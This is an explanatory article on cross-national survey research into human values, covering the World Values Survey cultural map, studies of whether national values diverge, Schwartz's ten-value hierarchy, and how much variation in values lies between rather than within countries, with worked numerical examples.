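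Twelve of the 64 societies had never taken part in the surveys before. The predictions for these twelve were off by 0.34 points on average, while guessing the world average each time would have been off by 0.99 points. Some predictions were still poor. Vietnam, for example, scored 1.15 points higher on self-expression than the formula predicted. Inglehart and Welzel made these predictions when the results were already available, although they published others for surveys still to come.

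The test supports more than modernisation theory, because two of the formula's four ingredients are historical.

### The case for religious and political history

The rival claim is that religious and political history keeps countries' values different even when the countries become equally rich. Political scientist Samuel Huntington expected old religious and linguistic divisions to revive after the Cold War. Sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued that each society develops along its own path, an idea he called "multiple modernities".

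The best evidence that wealth alone does not explain a country's values is that regional differences remain after Inglehart and Welzel adjust for income, the structure of the workforce and years of communist rule. Protestant Europe still scores 0.54 points higher than expected on self-expression, and the Orthodox countries score 0.50 lower. On the secular-rational axis, the Confucian countries of East Asia score 1.25 higher than expected and the English-speaking countries 0.72 lower. The United States, for example, is rich but fairly traditional.

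Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used surveys from 65 societies and found that values differ much less between religious groups within a society than between societies. A Catholic in a mostly Protestant country therefore probably shares more values with Protestant neighbours than with Catholics abroad. Inglehart and Baker conclude that schools and mass media pass on a national culture that religion once helped to form. This would explain why a country's religious past can still influence its values when few people go to church.

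Researchers cannot fully separate the influence of religion from that of wealth, because Protestant countries also tend to be rich. Inglehart and Welzel report how much of the difference between countries each set of factors explains.

| Axis | Economy alone | Culture zones alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 33% | 56% | 76% |
| Self-expression | 76% | 53% | 79% |

On the secular-rational axis, culture zones add 43 percentage points to what the economy explains, so history clearly matters there. On the self-expression axis they add only 3, but history may still matter, because either the economy or the culture zones could explain half of the total differences, and the figures can't show which is responsible.

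The result also depends on the model. In another model from the same article, economic factors explain 61 percent of the differences in self-expression. Adding years of communist rule raises this to 74 percent, and adding culture zones raises it to 84 percent. History, which includes communist rule, therefore adds 23 percentage points in this model.

Greece has an Orthodox history but was never communist. It scored 0.62 on self-expression, far above the Orthodox countries of the former Eastern bloc and about half a point above its predicted score. This suggests that Orthodoxy alone doesn't lower self-expression scores, though one country isn't enough to establish that.

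Inglehart and his co-authors accept that both development and history matter. The remaining dispute is over whether to expect differences in values to shrink as more countries become rich.

### How Jackson and Medvedev measured divergence

The broadest test of this question is *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024), which analysed WVS answers from 406,185 respondents in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Each country took part in at least two of the seven waves.

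Of the 1,011 items in the WVS file, they chose 40 that concern values and appear in every wave. They rescaled the answers much as Akaliyski and colleagues did, but to a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated the mean answer to each item in each country and wave, and measured divergence in two ways.

The first measure is the standard deviation of the country means on an item. If it rises from one wave to the next, countries are moving apart on that item. The second measure, called value distinctiveness, is a country's average distance from the world median across the 40 items. For example, Albania scored 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work when the world median was 0.55, so its distance on that item was 0.02. If most countries become more distinctive, values are diverging.

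Both measures rose, and countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 items. The seven items on which they diverged most were whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation increased by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for obedience.

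The more strongly an item correlated with Welzel's emancipative values, the more countries diverged on it (r = .54). His separate index of secular values had no significant link to divergence. The growing divide is therefore mainly about how far people may depart from what their family or community expects, and less about religion in general.

Average support for the freer view on the seven items rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but hardly changed in Asia and Africa. This is hard to reconcile with the World Values Survey's statement, in its account of the 2023 map, that "humanity as a whole" is undergoing an "emancipatory moral progression". Calling the change a "progression" is also a moral judgement, which no survey can confirm.

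Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the change with Australia and Pakistan. In their first surveys, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality for children. By the latest surveys, the figure had fallen to 18 percent in Australia and risen to 49 percent in Pakistan. Their other example, divorce, is less striking because the two countries were far apart from the start. Acceptance rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

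### The roles of income and geography

Jackson and Medvedev tested which characteristics make a country's values distinctive. Only income per head was significant. Inequality, globalisation, political rights and distance from the equator made no significant difference. The link with income held only in some regions: richer European countries were more distinctive than poorer ones, but income made no significant difference in Asia or Africa.

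Jackson and Medvedev also compared pairs of countries. Throughout the period, countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, as modernisation theory predicts. The standardised effect of geographic closeness on similarity in values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. By then, South Korea and Singapore were closer in values to each other than to Western countries of similar wealth. Countries with similar religious populations also had more similar values, even after allowing for income and location. They conclude that values have diverged globally but converged within regions.

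The evidence for growing regional similarity is weaker than the evidence for divergence, because the comparison covers only 11 countries (55 pairs) in the first wave and 52 (1,326 pairs) in the last. Part of the change could come from the larger and more varied sample.

### Canada and Hong Kong

Canada and Hong Kong come close to a natural experiment on how wealth affects values. Both had a GDP per head of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. If wealth alone determined values, values in the two places should have changed in much the same way.

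Canada's mean rating for the justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74, or from about 5.4 to 7.7 on the original ten-point scale. In Hong Kong it rose from 0.29 to 0.44, or from about 3.6 to 5.0. The gap between the two grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30.

Supporters of either theory can use these figures. Modernisation theory predicts that societies become more accepting as they grow richer, and both did, with scores rising by about half. But the gap already existed in 2000, when incomes were equal, so something other than current income must explain it. Huntington's followers would say it is Confucian tradition. It could also be that Canada became rich earlier and more of its people grew up in security. Hong Kong's return from British to Chinese rule in 1997 further complicates the comparison.

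On another question, Hong Kong and Canada became more alike. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality for children rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5. Jackson and Medvedev nonetheless cite this as an example of Hong Kong following its own path.

### How far the divergence goes

Across all 40 items, the divergence is small. Distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per wave, or less than 2 points on a scale of 100 over the six steps from the first wave to the last. Only a few items had large increases, and six of the top seven use the same ten-point scale of what is justifiable. These items deal with sex, marriage, birth and death, so they don't show that countries are moving apart as much on work, trust or politics. The 40 items also exclude any question that the WVS added after its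 first wave.

Divergence over forty years is compatible with later convergence. When almost everyone in most countries rejects homosexuality, national means sit near the bottom of the scale and can't differ much. They spread out once some countries begin to change, and they may draw together again if the others follow. Jackson and Medvedev raise a similar possibility about the Gulf states, which may not have been rich for long enough to become more secular. But if values in rich Asian countries don't change as new generations grow up in security, delay will no longer be a good explanation, and that will count against modernisation theory.

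Values could also seem to diverge because the WVS recruited more varied countries in later waves. Jackson and Medvedev checked this and found the same rise, 0.003 per wave, among the 54 countries with at least three waves, the 32 with at least four and the 18 with at least five. They also followed a fixed group of 33 countries through the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not change significantly after that. The divergence is therefore real, but much of it may have happened before 2010. Their other models suggest that it slowed gradually rather than stopping at a particular point.

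An earlier study by Kaasa and Minkov (2020) reached a somewhat different conclusion. According to Jackson and Medvedev, it compared 18 countries in the 1990s and 2010s and found a general shift, of varying size, towards traits typical of rich Western countries. Both findings can be true, just as most of Europe became more liberal while EU countries moved further apart.

Jackson and Medvedev's data end in 2022. The WVS interviewed Indians again in 2023, and the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports that these answers were added to the joint EVS/WVS file for 2017 to 2022. That file now covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions.

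### The first results from wave 8

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, and its organisers planned to finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. In May 2026, the survey's news page listed neither a dataset from the new wave nor a new cultural map. Some national teams have already published their own results.

The research organisation diaNEOsis and the National Centre for Social Research surveyed 1,200 people in Greece in March and April 2025. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) compares the answers with those from 2017. The average importance of God fell from 8.1 to 7 out of 10, while acceptance of homosexuality and abortion rose considerably, to 6.4 and 6.3. The share of Greeks who objected to homosexual neighbours fell from about a third to 19 percent. The share who think most people can be trusted rose by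 about 6 points, to only 14 percent. All these changes would move Greece towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map.

Other answers became less liberal. Support for a strong leader free from control by parliament or elections rose by 8.7 points to 17.7 percent, and support for military government rose by the same amount to 14.5 percent. The share who think university matters more for a boy than for a girl rose from 8 to 16 percent, although fewer people would now give men priority for scarce jobs. None of these questions is among the map's ten indicators, so Greece could move towards self-expression on the map while support for authoritarian rule grew. Some of the 2025 respondents came from an online panel, which may have affected the answers.

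More European results should follow. In *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, the Policy Institute at King's announced a £1 million grant for a British survey in 2026 with a random sample. In the Netherlands, communication researcher Mark Boukes is following some of the same people over time, with interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026 listed on his project page, *World Value Survey*. Most evidence about changing values compares different people in each wave, so it can't directly show whether individuals changed their minds. Because the Dutch panel can show this, it could be used to test how far value change depends on new generations replacing old ones.

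## Which values people rank highest in most countries

People in most countries value the welfare of those close to them more than wealth or control over others. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared samples from 63 nations and found that ten broad values ranked in much the same order in most of them. People in different countries can therefore disagree about divorce and homosexuality but still agree on which general goals matter most.

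The result depends on asking people about their own broad goals, whereas the EVS and the WVS ask mostly about specific acts and institutions. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, argues for asking about broad goals because answers to more specific questions also depend on circumstances. For example, Inglehart's short test for "materialists", people who put economic and physical security first, offers "fighting rising prices" as one possible goal for the country. When researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, because people are more likely to choose a goal when the problem it names is severe.

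### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten values from three needs that he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive and prosper.

| Value | What people who hold it want |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | to think and act independently, to create and explore |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge |
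| Hedonism | pleasure for themselves |
| Achievement | personal success by the standards of their society |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | safety and stability for themselves and their society |
| Conformity | to avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Tradition | to respect the customs of their culture or religion |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to them |
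| Universalism | the welfare of all people, and of nature |

The values form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, a person who pursues success often gains status too. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, since someone who focuses on their own success has less time to help others, and someone who seeks novelty tends to neglect old customs.

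Schwartz summarizes the circle of values as two conflicts. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience these two conflicts.

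The evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, which Akaliyski and colleagues used to map countries. Here it places questions close together when people answer them similarly. Schwartz applied it to answers from 11,128 people in Finland, Israel, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, collected in the first round of the European Social Survey. All 21 questions fell into the region of the value they were meant to measure, and the regions followed the predicted order with one small deviation. Ten values can be arranged in a circle in 181,440 different orders, so such a close match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

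The circle shows which values go together but not how important they are. A person who ranks power first and a person who ranks it last can fit the circle equally well.

### From portraits to priorities

To measure how important each value is to people, the European Social Survey uses 21 two-sentence portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. In the version for men, one of the portraits for power reads "It is important to him to be rich ..." One for benevolence reads "It's very important to him to help the people around him ..."

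Respondents say how much each person described is like them, choosing one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz's older questionnaire asks people to judge abstract words such as "power", which those with little schooling find difficult. The portraits don't require this, and his team simplified their language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every one.

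GESIS recommends reversing the answers so that 6 means "very much like me". A value's score s is then the average of its two or three portraits. If m is the person's average across all 21 portraits, the priority of that value is

p = s − m.

Anna and Ben are two invented respondents.

| | Average of all 21 answers | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's scores | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
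| Ben's scores | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Priorities of both | | +2 | +1 | −2 |

Anna's raw scores are higher than Ben's on every value, including power, but this may be only because Ben is slower to say that someone resembles him. After the subtraction, the two have identical priorities.

Subtracting each person's average corrects for such answering habits and also fits the theory. Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance. According to Borg and Bardi, researchers usually either subtract the average in this way or remove its influence statistically.

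The subtraction also removes real differences in how much people care overall. If Anna really cares more than Ben about everything, her priorities won't show it. And because a person's 21 adjusted answers always add up to zero, one value can rise only if at least one other falls. A population that becomes more worried about security will therefore show a lower priority for some other value, even if it cares about that value as much as before.

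Most of the scores are also imprecise because each is based on only two portraits. In the six countries, Cronbach's alpha was only .39 for tradition and .45 for self-direction. Schwartz accepts this because he chose the portraits to cover different sides of a value. For example, one tradition portrait is about following customs and the other is about being humble and modest.

### The common order

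Schwartz and Bardi used the older questionnaire, in which people rate 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers collected the data in 39 languages between 1988 and 1998. Schwartz and Bardi computed the ten scores from only the 45 items that had nearly the same meaning across cultures in earlier tests.

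The analysis covered three sets of samples: adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54 nations. Scores were adjusted so that each sample averaged 4, which removes differences between nations in how people use the rating scale, and every nation was given equal weight.

| Value | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
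| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence ranks first and power last in all three sets. The order in between is less certain. Among the adults, self-direction, universalism and security did not differ significantly, so their order from second to fourth may not reflect a real difference.

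Because these averages can hide disagreement between nations, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten scores with the average scores of the other nations in the set. A correlation of 1 would mean that a nation's scores rise and fall perfectly with those averages. The mean correlation was .92 for adults, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. Among the adult samples, it ranged from .80 in Chile to .97 among white South Africans.

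The order of values can differ meaningfully even when the correlation is high. American students, for example, had a correlation of .89 but ranked achievement second, hedonism third and universalism only seventh. Power, tradition and stimulation score so far below the other values that any country that also rates them low will have a fairly high correlation, even if it orders the rest differently.

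The adult samples are also less representative than the name suggests. The Chinese sample consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, the South African sample consisted of white employees in Midrand, and no sample came from North America. The other two sets, of teachers and students, cover far more nations, but both groups are better educated than most people.

By 2012, Schwartz's research covered 82 countries, and the average priorities of most groups still followed a similar order. The portraits also give much the same result as the older questionnaire. Schwartz reports that their average scores correlated at .95 among Israeli students, .99 among German students and .83 in two Italian samples. But he designed both questionnaires, so these are not independent replications.

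The European Social Survey used the 21 portraits in its first eleven rounds. For round 12, in 2025 and 2026, it replaced them with 20 shorter items that use the same wording for men and women. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely the same, but they couldn't test this before the new data came in.

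### Where the order is different

The clearest exceptions are in Africa. In all the black African samples, teachers and students on average rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Correlations with the common order averaged .80 for teachers and .73 for students in the African nations, and Ugandan students had the lowest, at .57. Students in Fiji (.62) and the Philippines (.69) also put conformity first.

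Schwartz and Bardi conclude that the African populations they studied share a different order of values, though poor measurement may explain some of the difference. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not clearly separate several of the ten values. But conformity still ranked first in samples from Ghana and Zimbabwe, which did not have this problem. The African samples also agreed closely with one another, with mean correlations of .92 for teachers and .94 for students, which random answers would not produce.

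India and China, the two most populous countries, also fit the common order less well than most. The correlation was .75 for Indian students, .81 for Chinese students and .75 for Chinese teachers, although it was .88 for Indian teachers. The common order counts every country equally regardless of population, so it describes the typical country better than the typical person.

### Same order, different levels

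Two countries can rank values in the same order and still differ considerably in how much weight they give each one. The priorities below are for two invented countries.

| Value | Country A (invented) | Country B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Self-direction | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Security | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Tradition | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Power | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Countries A and B rank the values in the same order, and the correlation is .93. But the ranking doesn't show how far apart the values are. Self-direction is 1.3 points ahead of tradition in country A and only 0.5 points ahead in country B, so people in country B will probably side with the family more often when a daughter wants to marry against its wishes.

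A sample of 149 teachers in Singapore ranked values in an order that had a correlation of .89 with the common order. Tradition came seventh, close to its usual eighth place among teachers. But they rated tradition 0.56 points above the international average for teachers, security 0.46 above it and self-direction 0.48 below it. Schwartz and Bardi calculate that the ratings for security, conformity and tradition were each about one standard deviation higher than usual. The comparison with other countries shows that these teachers were unusually conservative, although their ranking alone suggests that tradition mattered little to them.

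The same applies to groups other than nations. Teachers and students ranked the values in a similar order on average (a correlation of .93), but they differed significantly on eight of the ten values. For example, students cared more about stimulation and hedonism, and teachers more about tradition and security. How much of the variation in these values lies between countries rather than within them is a separate question.

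### Wording and social desirability

People in every country answer the same questions, so a flaw in the questions could make countries appear to agree when they don't. If the description of a rich man sounds greedy to everyone, power will rank low everywhere, regardless of how much people actually value it.

The European Social Survey's trial run in Britain and the Netherlands showed that wording can affect how highly a value ranks. Achievement came ninth of the ten values, although it had ranked between third and seventh in all earlier European samples. Schwartz suspected that one of the portraits sounded less socially desirable than the items in other questionnaires. In his original proposal, the man in the portrait "likes to impress other people", while in the final version he hopes they will recognise his achievements.

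Schwartz also added the word "very" to some portraits of widely admired goals, because otherwise almost everyone would have said the person described was like them. This helps distinguish between respondents, but it makes a value's average score depend partly on how strongly its portraits are worded.

Schwartz and Bardi tested how much the order depended on the items in the older questionnaire by randomly splitting the items for each value into two halves and comparing the resulting scores. Over 20 such splits, the scores from the two halves correlated at .82 on average, after a correction for the shorter questionnaires. The overall order is therefore fairly robust, but the rank of a value in the middle is not. The test also can't detect a bias that affects all the items for a value.

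People may also give the answers that make them look good. Schwartz and Bardi cite research from Finland and Israel in which people who tended to present themselves favourably did not generally rate values as more important than other people did. That is good evidence against individual exaggeration, but comparing individuals would not reveal a shared norm, such as nearly everyone playing down their interest in power by the same amount. Schwartz and Bardi say that explaining the order of values means explaining why some are more socially desirable than others.

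People's answers are at least related to what they do. In Schwartz's data on Israeli students, economics students scored 3.54 on power and humanities students 2.66. *The Human Values Scale*, a booklet of research summaries from the European Social Survey, includes Andrew Miles's analysis of 15 kinds of behaviour, from helping others to political activism, in 25 countries. Values predicted some of this behaviour in every country, and predicted more of it in countries with more personal freedom. This evidence shows that someone with a high power score probably does care more about power than someone with a low one. But because it only compares people with each other, it can't show that the average person really cares more about benevolence than about power.

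### Why shared values don't settle disputes

The portraits leave out most of what people argue about. A respondent can agree that everyone should have equal opportunities and still reject same-sex marriage, because the portrait does not mention same-sex marriage. Two people who both put benevolence first can disagree about abortion if only one thinks the fetus's welfare matters.

Countries can rank values in much the same order and still disagree widely about gay rights. According to the European Social Survey, almost everyone in the Netherlands and Sweden thinks gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while more than half of Hungarians disagree. Yet in Schwartz and Bardi's data, Hungary matched the common order more closely than either country. The correlation for teachers was .93 in Hungary, .88 in the Netherlands and .84 in Sweden, and Hungarian students also matched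 it most closely. The value data are older than the survey answers on gay rights, but the order of the ten values seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Differences in how strongly people hold these values are more informative than the order in which they rank them. The European Social Survey booklet summarises a study of over 35,000 people in 19 countries, based on data from 2014 and 2015. People who scored higher on universalism saw immigration as less of a threat to their culture, while those who scored higher on conformity and tradition saw it as more of a threat. Those who felt threatened had more negative attitudes to immigration. Universalism and conformity are only 0.23 points apart in the common order for adults, so a modest change in their relative scores could affect attitudes to immigration without changing most of the order.

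People in different countries might hold different attitudes even if they have the same priorities. In the same study, people's values influenced their views of immigration more strongly in countries whose culture emphasises individual autonomy.

### The needs of group life

Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking by what groups need to function. Groups most need cooperation among people who live closely together, especially in families. They also need members who work hard and solve problems, and they have to let people satisfy some of their own desires, or those people will stop contributing.

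Benevolence comes first because it makes people cooperate even when nobody is watching. Universalism helps people get along with strangers at school and at work, but it can weaken loyalty to the group during a conflict with outsiders. Self-direction encourages new ideas and rarely harms anyone else. Security and conformity prevent conflict, but they discourage innovation and require self-restraint. Hedonism and stimulation mainly serve the individual, so parents and teachers have little reason to encourage them. Power comes last because people who pursue it often exploit others, although a group needs to tolerate some ambition.

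Schwartz and Bardi point to household size to explain the results from the African samples. Many of these respondents probably grew up in households of more than ten people, with little privacy and several generations under one roof. They argue that such households need clear rules and obedience, and that a child who insists on acting independently causes more trouble there.

This account is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi developed it after they knew the ranking, and they call it tentative. The same three needs could have justified a different ranking. For example, conformity also helps people cooperate, and if it had ranked first everywhere, the argument about large households would have served as the general explanation.

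Values might also be similar because they spread from one society to another. Schwartz and Bardi tested this by checking whether nations resemble their own region more than the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the correlations within regions were only .01 higher on average, which suggests that neighbouring countries did not simply copy each other. But this comparison would miss influences that reached every region, such as modern schooling, and two of the three sets of samples consist entirely of teachers and students.

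The household explanation would be easier to test. If it is right, people from large, crowded homes should value conformity more and self-direction less than people from small homes in the same country, including in Europe.

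## How much of the difference lies between countries and how much within them

A national mean combines the answers of believers and atheists, students and pensioners, and people from large and small households. Two countries can therefore have different means even though most of their people give similar answers. To measure how strongly people's values are related to their country, researchers compare the differences between national means with the variation among people within each country.

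Researchers' estimates of how much of the difference lies between countries vary widely. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, cite one estimate that culture accounts for 2 percent of the variation between people, and others of up to 36 percent for some aspects of life. The result depends partly on which questions researchers choose. Researchers also disagree about what a national mean represents.

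### How to calculate the between-country share

The between-country share is the fraction of all variation in people's answers that is due to differences between national means. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation. They measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, so that

between-country share = variance of national means / (variance of national means + variance within countries).

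Suppose people in two countries of equal size rate the importance of tradition. The means are 4.0 and 4.5, and the standard deviation in each country is 1. The overall mean is 4.25, so each national mean is 0.25 points away from it, and the variance of the national means is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance within each country is 1, which makes the total variance 1.0625. The difference between the countries therefore accounts for 0.0625/1.0625, or about 6 percent, of the total variance. The other 94 percent is variation among people in the same country.

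If the ratings in each country follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 80 percent. A random person from the higher country gives a higher rating than a random person from the lower one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two curves were identical. Knowing someone's country also doesn't help much in guessing their rating. Guessing the national mean for each person gives an average squared error only 6 percent smaller than guessing 4.25 for everybody.

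A survey would still detect this gap easily, because with 1,200 respondents in each country, half a point is about twelve times the standard error of the difference. A difference between countries can therefore be statistically clear even when a person's country does little to predict their values.

The same calculation works for other scores, including the alignment scores that measure how close a language model's answers are to each respondent's.

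### Agreement on broad values

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much value priorities vary across countries and how much people within a country share them. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values.

| Source | Samples | Countries | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's older questionnaire | students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
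| The portraits of people | representative | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | representative | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere rate values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence (roughly, making one's own choices, being close to others and being good at what one does) as highly important, and there is high consensus about them.

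If a value is part of a shared national culture, people should agree on it within a country but not across countries. Conformity was the only value with a pattern that suggested this. It also ranked first in Schwartz and Bardi's African samples, contrary to the usual order.

Narrower items can vary more between countries than the broad values they belong to. According to Palikot and colleagues, differences between countries accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in the item "being devout" in Fischer and Schwartz's data, and other studies have found about 40 percent for religiosity.

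The main conclusion is more convincing because it rests on three sources. Data from students and teachers would be weak evidence on its own, because university students in different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their compatriots. The other two sources use samples that represent whole populations, so they don't have this problem.

Countries might also look more alike than they are because people compare themselves with those around them. A fairly obedient person in a very obedient society may say that obedience matters only moderately to them. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this reference-group effect and for differences in how people use rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

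Random error can make the between-country share look too small. When people misread a question or answer carelessly, the variation within a country grows, but the national mean hardly moves. If such errors made up half of the variance within each of the two invented countries, the between-country share for people's true ratings would be 0.0625/0.5625, or 11 percent instead of 6. Scores based on only two portraits contain a good deal of error, so low shares for them probably understate the role of country. Even at 11 percent, though, most of the variation would be within countries.

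### The same types of people in every country

Inglehart and Welzel took the opposite view in 2010. They defended the use of national means by arguing that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". As evidence, they drew an ellipse on their cultural map to show the average standard deviation within countries, and it covered only a tiny part of the map.

The ellipse makes countries look more uniform than they are. If it extends one standard deviation in each direction, and people's scores on the two axes are unrelated and follow bell curves, it contains only about 39 percent of a country's people. Many of the rest would be in parts of the map where other countries have their means.

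Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, use Schwartz's values to challenge the claim. Magun and Rudnev had found earlier that the averages of European countries, including the formerly communist ones, differ by much less than two standard deviations, so their populations overlap considerably.

The new study classifies individuals rather than averaging their answers. It covers 61,299 respondents to the European Social Survey from 33 countries, including Turkey, Israel and Cyprus, mostly interviewed in 2008 and 2009. Magun and colleagues compute each person's priorities from the 21 portraits and then apply latent class analysis. This method assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. It estimates each group's pattern and size, then uses these to calculate the probability that a given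 respondent belongs to each group.

Magun and colleagues found six value classes across Europe. The classes differ in which values people put first and in how strongly they prefer them. The largest class, with 38 percent of respondents, has the weakest preferences, which surprised the researchers. Every country has all six classes, but in different proportions.

If three types of people rate security at 3, 4 and 5, two countries can have different mean ratings just because they have different proportions of each type.

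| | Type rating 3 | Type rating 4 | Type rating 5 | National mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (invented) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Country B (invented) | 20% | 40% | 40% | 4.2 |

The means differ by 0.4 points, but people of the same type give the same answer in both countries. A person of the third type in country A has more in common with two fifths of the people in country B than with four fifths of their compatriots.

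The classes are more evenly sized in Nordic and Western European countries than in post-communist and Mediterranean ones. Magun and colleagues suggest that development explains this, because change starts with a few people who adopt the values of more advanced countries. This explanation assumes that the South and East are on the same path as the North and West, which modernisation theorists and their critics disagree about.

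Finding every class in every country is a fairly weak test of similarity, because national samples are large and a class with very few members in a country still counts as present. The proportion of people in each class is more informative, since it shows how a country is divided. Latent class analysis can divide people into types even when their values vary smoothly, so the number six shouldn't be taken too literally. Some people in the largest class may have no strong priorities, while others may have given similar answers to all 21 portraits just to get through them.

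Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke also argue that averages are inadequate and that researchers should describe a country by the distribution of its people's values. An average can't show, for example, whether the same people value both tradition and self-direction. If both values average 4 in two countries, everyone in the first may hold both moderately, while the second may be split evenly between people who care about tradition and people who care about self-direction. Their politics would probably be very different.

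### Groups based on values

In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) grouped people by their values. They used the joint EVS and WVS data for 81 countries between 1980 and 2020 and reduced about 200 questions to their main dimensions. They then divided each country's respondents into two groups whose members' values were as similar as possible.

Their measure is closely related to the between-country share. They define the antagonism between two people as the squared distance between their values. If E is the average antagonism between two random people in a country, and E′ is the average between two people in the same group, the division into groups reduces antagonism by

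r = (E − E′)/E.

The share of the variance that lies between countries is also the proportion by which the average squared difference between two people falls when both come from the same country. In the two-country example, the average squared difference is 2.125 for two people drawn from the combined population and 2 for two people from the same country. The reduction is 0.125/2.125, which is again about 6 percent.

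For the most recent wave, Desmet and colleagues report these average reductions.

| How they divide a country's people | Reduction in antagonism |
|---|---|
| Two groups based on values | 41.51% |
| Religious groups | 13.36% |
| Supporters of political parties | 9.03% |
| Ethnic groups | 3.36% |
| Men and women | 1.26% |

Knowing that two people in a country are both women, or belong to the same ethnic group, therefore tells you little about whether they share values. Desmet and colleagues stress that gender, ethnicity and religion still matter socially, but argue that values are very mixed within groups based on them. They divide each country separately, so their comparison doesn't include nationality.

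The groups based on values were bound to reduce the variance most, since the algorithm chooses them to make that reduction as large as possible. It would find two groups even in a country without rival camps. If opinions on a single dimension follow a bell curve, cutting the curve in the middle reduces the variance by about 64 percent. With several dimensions the reduction is smaller. A reduction of 41.51 percent therefore doesn't prove that societies consist of two camps. The comparison between religion, party, ethnicity and gender is more informative because nobody chose those groups to fit the answers.

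Desmet and colleagues' results for the United States show that groups can move apart while the population as a whole becomes no more divided. The reduction from the two value groups has remained around 40 percent for four decades. Before 2000, differences between supporters of different parties accounted for less than 5 percent of all antagonism. The share rose to 10 percent by the mid-2000s and to about 15 percent in the last decade. The researchers conclude that the parties now match divisions that already existed.

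### The case for national culture

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov (2021) defend the use of national means against these comparisons. They argue that culture is by definition collective, and that a focus on individual differences contradicts the concept. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws people who grow up in a country towards its central tendency. Other groups also influence people, they argue, but those groups stay within the nation's orbit.

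World Values Survey data support this. Individuals' values form concentric circles around the centre of their nation. When plotted, various groups within five large countries formed distinct national clusters. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, as well as social and demographic categories, explained negligible variation beyond what nations already explained.

Their other argument is that averaging many people's answers removes random noise and arbitrary individual variation, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged answers by town or region, most of the remaining variation was between countries. According to Magun and colleagues, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) had already found that regions with similar values often belong to the same country.

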